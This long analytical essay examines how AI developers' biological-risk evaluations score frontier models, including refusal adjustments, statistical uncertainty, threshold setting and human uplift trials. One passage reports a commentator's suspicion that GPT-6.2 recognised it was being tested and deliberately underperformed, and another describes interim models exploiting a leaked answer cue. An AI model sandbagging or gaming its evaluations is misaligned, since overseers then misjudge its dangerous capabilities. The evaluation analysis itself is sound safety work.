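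Astra's pass depends on the adjustment for refused questions. It got 38 of the 60 questions right, and the adjustment added the 16 it refused. The line is at 48, so without the adjustment Astra would have had to answer at least 10 of those 16 correctly. It probably could have, because it got 38 of the other 44 right. But a model may refuse the hardest questions, since the most sensitive knowledge is often the most specialised. If Astra could only have guessed at those 16, it would have got about 4 right and stayed below the line.

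OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, released at the end of October for approved life science organisations, provides a check. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as Astra and no additional training, but a looser limit on what it will answer. Its refusal rate on the tacit knowledge set was 9.4%, compared with 29.2% for Astra. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% under ordinary marking and 85.0% after the adjustment. OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts at each question, so a question that the model sometimes refused could still count as answered.

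GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 47 questions correctly, one short of the line, and the adjustment added 4 for questions it refused. It refused 12 fewer questions than Astra and got 9 more right. If its other answers were the same as Astra's, it correctly answered about three quarters of the questions that only Astra refused. At that rate, it would get 3 of its 4 refused questions right and finish with 50. The adjustment therefore probably puts Astra on the correct side of the line, but Astra's real lead over the line is more likely to be 2 questions than the 6 that its adjusted score implies.

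Scores from a helpful-only model would make most of this guesswork unnecessary. OpenAI had such a model for Astra and reports its scores on the tests for the Critical threshold. OpenAI had trained the ordinary model to refuse many of the requests in those tests. For the four High tests, OpenAI reports only the ordinary and adjusted scores.

The adjustment also makes models harder to compare. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, which raised its adjusted scores without making it more capable. OpenAI acknowledges this and attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training.

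SecureBio's method has a different weakness, because the questions a model answers may not be typical of the test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and it scored higher on the rest than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly the whole test. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its charts. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 8 of the other 10 right, it scores 8% if refusals count as wrong, 80% if they are excluded, and 98% if they count as correct.

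All three methods assume that testers can recognise a refusal. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 often declined to help and then helped anyway. On one task on planning protein design, it refused in every run but still earned points, because the safer alternative it proposed met many of the criteria for the original task. Leaving those runs out would hide real help, which gives some support to OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes.

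### How firm each result is

Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA is 8.6 points below the line, and some of that gap could be down to which 108 questions happen to be on the test. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if someone drew a new set of similar questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*:

√(0.4537 × 0.5463 / 108) ≈ 0.048

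The standard error is 4.8 points, so the gap between Astra's score and the line is about 1.8 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance. A rough 95% range for Astra's score is 36% to 55%, which just includes the line.

The line itself is also uncertain. Among 19 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score. If the 19 were a random sample, there would be about a 90% chance that the true 80th percentile was somewhere between the seventh-best score and the best. The Astra card doesn't include the individual scores, so readers can't convert this range into points. But if the line had a standard error of 5 points, the combined error would be

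√(4.8² + 5²) ≈ 6.9 points,

and the gap would be only about 1.25 standard errors. This may exaggerate the doubt a little. The experts and the model presumably faced the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores, and part of the error would cancel out. Astra is probably below the line on ProtocolQA, but the result is too weak to count as good evidence that it lacks the ability.

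TroubleshootingBench has more questions, 156, but they come in groups of three about the same procedure. A model that understands a procedure will tend to get all three right, so the questions give less information than 156 unrelated ones would. In the extreme case, where each group gives no more information than a single question, the standard error of Astra's ordinary score is 6.9 points, and its 12-point lead is about 1.7 standard errors. Even in that case, chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point lead after the adjustment.

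Astra's lead on the VCT is about nine standard errors under ordinary marking, and it would remain under any plausible change to the marking or the group of experts. None of the other three tests gives such a clear result.

Scores also depend on how testers run the model. Infobae reports that on October 30 OpenAI corrected Astra's result on World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had used web search and the comparison models' runs had not. The computing budget matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer, and OpenAI expects the Pro model to do better in some areas for that reason. None of these effects would change the VCT verdict, but a larger computing budget might be enough to move a model across the line on ProtocolQA.

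### Three tests out of four, or one out of two

OpenAI may retire two tests, the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench. It thinks that the first could be saturated, meaning that models score too high for the test to tell them apart, and that the second may be getting close. It had already raised both concerns in the GPT-5.6 card. Both subjects still appear in the contents of the card published with GPT-Rosalind-6.

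The case for retiring the tacit knowledge set is fairly good, because Astra's adjusted score of 90% is similar to those of past models and leaves little room for a better model to stand out. TroubleshootingBench is further from its ceiling. Even with every refusal counted as correct, Astra failed more than a third of the questions. OpenAI doesn't explain why it considers this test close to saturation. Perhaps some of the remaining questions are faulty, or OpenAI means that new models now routinely pass the line.

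If routine passes are a reason to retire a test, the VCT should be retired too. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% when run without Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Astra then scored 57.8%. All three scores are far above 31%, yet OpenAI has not proposed retiring the VCT. The test still shows gradual progress, which is useful for comparing models, but its pass-or-fail result is no longer in doubt.

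Retiring the two candidate tests would also change what the remaining tests cover. These two are the ones OpenAI designed specifically to measure tacit knowledge, and both use unpublished material. ProtocolQA, which would stay, uses well-known published procedures. The VCT covers some tacit knowledge, but only in virology.

OpenAI has already retired its two tests for High capability in cybersecurity because models had saturated them. That did little harm, because OpenAI was by then testing Astra against the Critical threshold, which has its own tests. In biology, though, OpenAI's current verdict still relies on the High tests.

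Without the two tests, Astra would have a pass on the VCT and a failure on ProtocolQA. The verdict would then depend on the rule for combining the results (the aggregation rule), which OpenAI doesn't state. The table applies four possible rules to Astra's refusal-adjusted scores.

| Possible rule for a High verdict | All four tests | VCT and ProtocolQA only |
|---|---|---|
| At least one score is above its line | High | High |
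| More than half of the scores are above their lines | High | Not High |
| Every score is above its line | Not High | Not High |
| The scores are above their lines on average | High, by 15.1 points | High, by 11.7 points |

Removing the tests changes the verdict only under the majority rule, which is also the rule a reader would most naturally infer from OpenAI's remark that three out of four scores were above the line. Under ordinary marking, Astra passes two of the four tests, so the majority rule wouldn't give a High verdict even now.

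OpenAI's framework comes closest to treating one score as enough, since a single score above its threshold at least prevents OpenAI from ruling out the capability. But the Safety Advisory Group uses its judgment when results are mixed.

The group has good reason to want that freedom, because tests can fail in ways that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. OpenAI dropped one of its protein design tests partly because some interim versions of its model had picked up a clue about the answers from the name of a setting in the test software. A group bound by a formula would have had to use such a score until someone amended the formula.

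The four results also overlap. A model trained on a lot of writing about laboratory work tends to do well on several of the tests, so three passes are weaker evidence than three unrelated results would be. The tests aren't interchangeable, though. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra training in biology, but not specifically in virology, and the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology test in its card except the VCT.

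OpenAI could publish a default rule and promise to explain any departure from it, while keeping its freedom to judge. The rule would need to cover retired tests. If OpenAI retires a test because models always pass it, the company should carry the last result forward and count it as a pass. Otherwise, there would be less evidence of a model's capability because models had become too good at the test.

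So far, changes in the scores have had no visible effect on the determination. In November, thezvi noted that GPT-6.2 had scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level evaluations, and OpenAI still determined that the new models were High. A slight fall need not change the determination, especially if every score stays on the same side of its threshold. He suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, in which case the lower scores would understate its ability. The new card lists the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess High capability and the "additional informational assessments" under separate headings, so readers can at least tell which tests the company means to count.

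### Similar tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has used closely related tests. Its 2025 evaluations of Claude Opus 4 included a multimodal virology test and LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that contains ProtocolQA. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from performing worse than world-class experts on the VCT to comfortably outperforming them. In 2025, Anthropic also published cutoff scores for some of its tests, including the long virology tasks.

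Anthropic would learn nothing new about its lower threshold, the one for non-novel weapons, from another high score in virology troubleshooting, because it already accepts that its newest models have the capabilities in question. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judges that the model has these capabilities, which it calls CB-1, and explains that Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A year earlier, with Opus 4, Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule such help out.

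The open question at Anthropic is now whether its models reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not, and judged the same of Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the later decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't said clearly what higher number would have changed it. OpenAI gives such a number for each of the four tests for its High threshold, but not for the four together.

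Google doesn't publish the values of its internal alert thresholds, so outsiders have less information to go on. According to SecureBio, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first frontier model to outscore every expert on the VCT. That would put it well above OpenAI's 31% line, but outsiders can't tell from the score how close Google thinks the model is to a critical capability level.

Companies that use the same test don't report it in the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from all three companies against STREAM, a set of criteria for what developers should disclose about such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, at least in part. The best-reported test in Anthropic's card for Opus 4 met 11 of 23. The best-reported tests in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the VCT, met 5 of 19.

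OpenAI's own reporting has varied since then. The text of its June 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 describes the same four tests, two under different names, and says that the model met the High threshold. It states what counts as a pass for two design tests but not for these four, so a reader would need the Astra card for that.

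## Whether test scores predict real help to novices

Even a fully reported score describes only what a model did on its own, while the thresholds are about what people can do with its help. Measuring that help takes a trial with people, and researchers have published only a few.

### What a trial has to contain

A good trial of whether a model helps beginners with a task, such as keeping a yeast culture alive, decides at random who uses the model. If the beginners chose for themselves, the keenest might all choose the model, and they would probably have done well anyway. The group without the model needs internet access, because the thresholds count only help that a novice would otherwise have lacked. Both groups need the same task and the same definition of success. The researchers should fix these before anyone starts, or they could later pick whichever measure gave the result they hoped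 for.

The trial also has to be big enough, especially when few people succeed. If 5 of 50 beginners succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled. But if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in five.

### Trials at a desk

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind with GPT-4, the large language model (LLM) behind ChatGPT at the time. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*, the participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people within each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, then gave everyone tasks about each stage of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4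 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" but added that the effect was too small to be conclusive. An inconclusive trial is a poor basis for the upper limit implied by "at most". Walsh (2024) also thought that OpenAI may have overstated its results. He had the same doubt about RAND, which had studied only the planning of an attack but concluded that such models didn't increase the risk of one.

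Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 found an uplift of 2.53 times, but the trial's threshold for significant additional risk may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic had set that threshold beforehand at 5 times the internet group's score. The group scored 25%, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out, so the threshold was 125%. Anthropic's card doesn't give the range of the scale, but if it ended at 100%, no model could have managed more than 4 times. The lower threshold, 2.8 times, would have been a score of 70%, only 7 points above what Opus 4 achieved.

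*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology problems, including the VCT, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. They got about 5% right with only the internet and more than 17% with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their VCT score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, which is above the virologists' average.

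The headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). This appears to be a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their scores were about three and a half times as high as those of novices without models.

Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered most of the questions. They alternated between working with and without the models, so differences between people can't explain the result, but ten is a small sample. They also lack basic technical training, so they aren't novices as developers' frameworks use the term. The researchers randomly assigned only the second group, 47 people with technical backgrounds who did the coding and design tasks.

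The trial also used the kind of questions that developers already put to models directly. A participant could do well just by passing on the model's answer, and many would have done better if they had. On a molecular biology test, the novices with models averaged 25%, while a model working alone scored 49%. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The trial establishes that novices can get much of a model's knowledge out of it, which was not a given, but not whether that knowledge would help them complete an experiment.

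On one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, the models made no difference. Participants scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this left the models little to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which may have affected the scores. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that much of the uplift on the other sets came from finding the right information.

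The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a similar result for a more practical task. Non-experts who used models to write laboratory instructions had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet. The report doesn't give the underlying success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Odds 4.7 times as high could mean a success rate of 34% compared with 10% for the internet-only group, or 76% compared with 40%.

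### A trial at the bench

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial in which novices did the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material.

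The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and made them pick their own supplies from a list that included useless ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was whether someone completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

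Four people with models did so, compared with five without. The models gave no visible help on this measure, but they gave some on others. With models, 69% of participants kept their cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial found no significant uplift, but it was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, but only nine people finished. The 95% range for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required roughly 250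 people in each group. After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The setting could bias the result in either direction. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and it split the work into separate tasks. But participants had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas a determined attacker might take a year. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

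*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of this result. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting did best. Seventeen is a small group, but the finding should worry anyone who relies on experts to predict how novices will perform. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent when it asked seven specialists how much the model would help people at various levels.

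#### Other laboratory studies

The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers, and more motivated participants may have both used the model more and succeeded more often. In Active Site's study, heavy users did not do significantly better at growing cells.

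*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* notes that OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1-preview mentioned a hands-on laboratory test in development. In 2025, OpenAI said it was investing in studies of novices doing harmless stand-in tasks and had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory. A pilot at Los Alamos gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless task with bacteria. It found no significant difference between those with access to a model and those without, but with only ten people it could have missed even a large one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models.

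### Why desk and bench disagree

The published ratios look comparable but measure different things.

| Trial | Without a model | With a model | Published ratio | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | Average marks for a written plan |
| Biology problems on a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 | Odds of a correct answer |
| Writing laboratory instructions | Not given | Not given | 4.7 | Odds of a feasible set of instructions |
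| Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | Share of people who completed all three |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the contrast to mean that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. Hands-on skill must explain part of the contrast. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because healthy cells are easier to recognise from a video than from a description.

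But the models were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times for its article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Few novices could spot these errors, though an expert might have.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the model group's transcripts and notebooks to see where people had failed at joining DNA. The first step was to choose the right pieces from a list, which needs a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and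 the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, not 21%.

That 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who got the first step right were probably more able or more careful than the rest. Still, it shifts much of the blame from the novices' manual skill to the models' advice, which improves with new models. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak basis for security because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Active Site's trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the participants without models learned to keep cells alive, a task that people had expected to depend on learning from a mentor.

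Some of the disagreement could also arise because so few novices finish the whole job that even a large relative effect is a difference of a few people. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who get the thinking part of a job right from 20% to 80%, and 10% of them manage the hands-on part with or without a model. Success at the whole job then rises from 2% to 8%. Both rates quadruple, but in a trial with 77 people in each group, on average about two would finish without the model and six with it. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. Active Site's pooled estimate, however, is evidence against a fourfold effect, at least for the models of 2025.

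### What happens as the models age

Participants in Active Site's study mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and gained access to GPT-5 partway through the study. In 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every model it had previously tested on three of its four knowledge tests, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered the novices, and that they handle badly written questions better.

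As models improve, a negative result becomes outdated much faster than a positive one. If novices did better on written problems with o3, they will probably do at least as well with a model that knows more, provided it doesn't refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues' main finding therefore still holds, and may now be an underestimate. If novices failed to complete laboratory work with o3, they might succeed with a better model. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 is now only of historical interest.

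Trials will always lag behind new models. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an article for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The article suggests running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. The plan is a sensible response to the delay, but it works only if the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

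### Epoch AI's case for precaution on weak evidence

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the biology evaluations of eight developers soon after Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4. It counted how many were benchmarks, meaning sets of questions that a computer can mark. Four of Anthropic's ten evaluations for Opus 4 were benchmarks (40%), as were two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini (50%) and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). These numbers are small, and they don't show how much weight each company gave to each test. As far as Epoch AI knew, four other developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran biology evaluations.

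Epoch AI argues that a low benchmark score is good evidence of low risk, while a high score is ambiguous. It considers the VCT the most informative of the common tests. It trusts ProtocolQA less, because an attacker could look up the correct version of each procedure. Most of the other evaluations came with so little detail that outsiders had to take the results on trust. None of them really tested hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles.

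Epoch AI concluded from this that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying the stricter protections, because the same evidence left the danger plausible and only better studies could have reduced the uncertainty.

The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's rule at the time required the company to show that the capability was absent, and weak evidence can't show that. Active Site has since run one of the better studies, which tested hands-on skill. It did not test whether novices could get access to a laboratory, because Active Site provided one.

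### Which verdicts the trials support

For the models of mid-2025, the trials best support a finding of "cannot rule out". Active Site's laboratory trial included Claude Opus 4, so it provides a later check on Anthropic's decision, and its results do not contradict that decision. They are consistent with a twofold uplift and with no uplift. A company could cite the trial as one of several reasons to declare those models below the threshold, but only nine participants finished, too few for the trial alone to support a finding of "not reached".

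The published trials are also too few to show that a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold. That threshold is about novices creating known threats, and no published trial has found that a model significantly increased the number of novices who completed even a harmless version of the whole process. The desk trials are better evidence that models help people plan and find information. That help might count as "meaningful assistance" on a loose reading, but OpenAI's wording also requires it to enable novices to create known threats.

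The laboratory trial tested much weaker models than those now on sale, so it doesn't show whether current models would really help novices. It therefore doesn't justify relaxing the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, although Anthropic needs other evidence to support that judgment. The trial doesn't undermine a precautionary determination either, because a developer can make one without establishing whether the model would help novices.

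None of this directly shows whether models help specialists create something new. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that specialists are more important to study than novices, because models will probably make specialists dangerous first.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to suppose that a repeat of Active Site's trial found 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without. After seeing the original trial's results, they expected only about 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Nobody has yet published such a repeat to check that forecast against, and the forecasters had been wrong about the original trial.

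## Decisions on the higher threshold for experts and new threats

OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, called CB-2, mainly concern help for specialists. In their autumn 2026 releases, both companies concluded that their models were still below these thresholds in biology. Google made no equivalent decision because its framework has no separate threshold for experts or new threats.

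These decisions are harder to support than the ones about novices. For the High threshold, OpenAI could compare its model with working virologists who answered the same questions, but it can't make that comparison for a weapon nobody has designed. Anthropic can at least name a reference group, the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a CB-2 model could replace, but it can't watch them do the task either. Both companies are also claiming that their models lack an ability, and a better prompt or a new tool could prove them wrong.

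### OpenAI's four prediction tests

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI names creative ideas and pathogen design as two of the bottlenecks that keep experts from creating new threats. Its four tests for the Critical threshold assess design indirectly, by giving the model some of the results of a real laboratory experiment and having it predict the rest. In one test, the model sees the measured effects of about half of 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein and estimates the effects of the others. Three of the four tests use unpublished data, so the model shouldn't have seen the answers in training.

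| What the model predicts | Line | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy carrier form | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well viruses and host cells match | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The four tests use different scales. On the first, a model scores 1 if it ranks every variant correctly and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. On the second, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The third gives a composite score. On the fourth, a model scores badly if it gave a low probability to mutations that later appeared. If that score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, Astra gave those mutations probabilities about 24 times lower than the line requires.

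Refusals don't explain these results. OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of Astra on the three new tests, and it did slightly better than the ordinary model on two of them and slightly worse on the one with the human protein. Chance is an unlikely explanation on the first test, where the model ranks 1,100 variants, because Astra is 0.07 below the line and the standard error is about 0.02.

Astra also improved little on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scored nearly the same on the gene-therapy test and the test about viruses and host cells. Astra's clearest gain was on the human protein test, where Sol had scored 0.30.

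### Where the lines come from

The weak point is where OpenAI set the lines. If it had put the first one at 0.5 instead of 0.6, both Astra and Sol would have been above it. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on this test, which provides a baseline, but OpenAI says only that it set the line with guidance from experts inside and outside the company.

For the other three tests, OpenAI held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts. For the mutation test, it also looked at how well someone could predict new mutations from where mutations had recurred in other runs of the experiment. OpenAI says all three thresholds are difficult to set, and it expects to change both the thresholds and the methods.

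Fourteen people are too few to set a number like this very precisely. Suppose their answers for the human protein test had been spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9. If the fourteen were a random sample of such experts, there would be about a 94% chance that the median expert's answer was between their fourth-lowest and fourth-highest answers, or roughly between 0.44 and 0.76. Astra's 0.40 would be just outside that range. OpenAI doesn't publish the answers, so readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed on 0.60 or disagreed sharply and compromised.

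A larger survey would narrow the range but wouldn't remove an error that all the experts share. Nobody has seen a model enable an expert to create a new threat, so nobody knows how well such a model would score at predicting protein measurements. Virologists also made the least accurate forecasts of the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, which was much closer to their daily work. Still, asking outsiders is better than letting the company choose alone, since a lower cutoff could oblige it to halt development.

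Most of the lines for the High threshold have a plain meaning because they are scores that four out of five specialists don't exceed, but a score of 0.60 has no such meaning. OpenAI doesn't explain what an expert could do with a model that scores 0.60 but couldn't do with one that scores 0.40.

A developer could give human specialists the same tests it gives its models. Anthropic has done this for one of its CB-2 tests, which involves modelling and designing genetic sequences. It developed the test with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, and compares the model's performance with that of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. This comparison helps readers understand what a model's score means, though beating these people wouldn't prove that the model could replace a weapons scientist.

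### From four low scores to a verdict

OpenAI reasons that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" because none of the four results is above the line. This is a claim about how OpenAI will treat the model, which is weaker than a finding that the model lacks the ability. But OpenAI also describes the four results in that sentence as not being above "the Critical threshold", as if the lines on the tests were the threshold itself.

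The argument has some force if design is a necessary step and the tests are easier than the real work. OpenAI says the human protein test is easier. Real design is open-ended, whereas in the test the model only has to fill in missing measurements for a familiar protein, so a model that does badly may well be far from designing anything dangerous. One real obstacle would be enough to keep a model below the threshold, however good it was at everything else.

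A model can also reach Critical by carrying out the whole production of a biological threat, even a known one, without human intervention. This requires no new design, so low scores on design tests are irrelevant to it. The Astra card includes no Critical-level test of laboratory work. OpenAI commissioned a simulation of such work for GPT-6.2 but set no threshold for the results.

The tests also measure the model alone, while the first way of reaching Critical involves an expert. Suppose a project has ten hard problems, of which a team can solve six and a model can solve five. The model looks weaker than the team, but if its five include the four the team can't solve, the two together can finish the project.

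Predicting and designing aren't quite the same skill either. About a week after the GPT-6.2 card came out, OpenAI announced medical results with the same family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five chosen targets. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), a partner laboratory made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 attached. Specialised models wrote the sequences and helped choose the candidates, so the results aren't due to GPT-6.2 alone.

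That is a success rate of 11%, which would be a terrible score on a prediction test but is workable for design, because a laboratory can make a few hundred candidates and keep the ones that work. The result therefore weakens the inference that a model that predicts poorly can't design. It is not evidence that GPT-6.2 is Critical, since designing useful medical proteins is far from designing a new pathogen.

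OpenAI was more cautious about Astra in cybersecurity than in biology, pausing some cybersecurity work before it reached a conclusion. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that preliminary cybersecurity tests had shown a large advance. The biology tests did not show one, so the difference in treatment is defensible. But the biology evidence is better described as showing no sign of the capability than as ruling it out, and OpenAI's wording could mean either.

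### The tests OpenAI retired

OpenAI previously used three tests for the Critical threshold. It kept the one on gene-therapy carriers and replaced the other two after reporting Astra's scores on them one last time. Astra scored below the cutoff on both, so replacing them didn't change the conclusion. OpenAI says it started work on the replacements before it began testing Astra.

One of the retired tests showed the model five similar proteins and asked which would attach to a target. Exactly one always did, but the test was not meant to reveal that to the model. The threshold score was 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgment of OpenAI's specialists. Sol had scored 7.6%, and Astra scored 0.0% both with and without its refusal training.

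Astra scored zero, although someone who knew no biology would score 20% by picking one protein at random each time. Astra presumably did worse because it kept naming several proteins or none. The name of a setting leaked to some interim versions that there was a single right answer. That information alone was enough to take a model two thirds of the way to the line, so a model's score on this test could depend more on its assumptions about the format than on its knowledge of proteins.

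In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences that certain proteins should attach to, and its designs were compared with those of a free design program. OpenAI required a 90% win rate because the free program was fairly weak. Astra won 11% of the time. Another computer model scored the designs by predicting how well each would work, and no laboratory checked the predictions. OpenAI worried that a higher win rate might eventually show only that a model had learned to imitate the scoring model's mistakes.

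This is a good reason to prefer laboratory measurements, and the new tests are probably better than the old ones. But OpenAI's earlier Critical verdicts rested partly on tests in which it has since found serious faults. Some faults in the new tests may also appear only after they have been used on a few models.

### What the November card adds

thezvi finds small net progress since GPT-6 Astra on the Critical-level tests in the GPT-6.2 card. He doubts that the new models should be classified as Critical but isn't confident that they shouldn't be.

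Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new exploratory tests. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. With so few results, a hit rate of about half would have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Another test asks the model to invent methods for computational biology and scores each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. This test covers the bottleneck that the four prediction tests leave out.

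OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would produce ideas for new threats. They worked in a secure setting, and OpenAI hasn't published specific findings. Overall, the experts concluded that the model had trouble combining known concepts into anything creative or novel.

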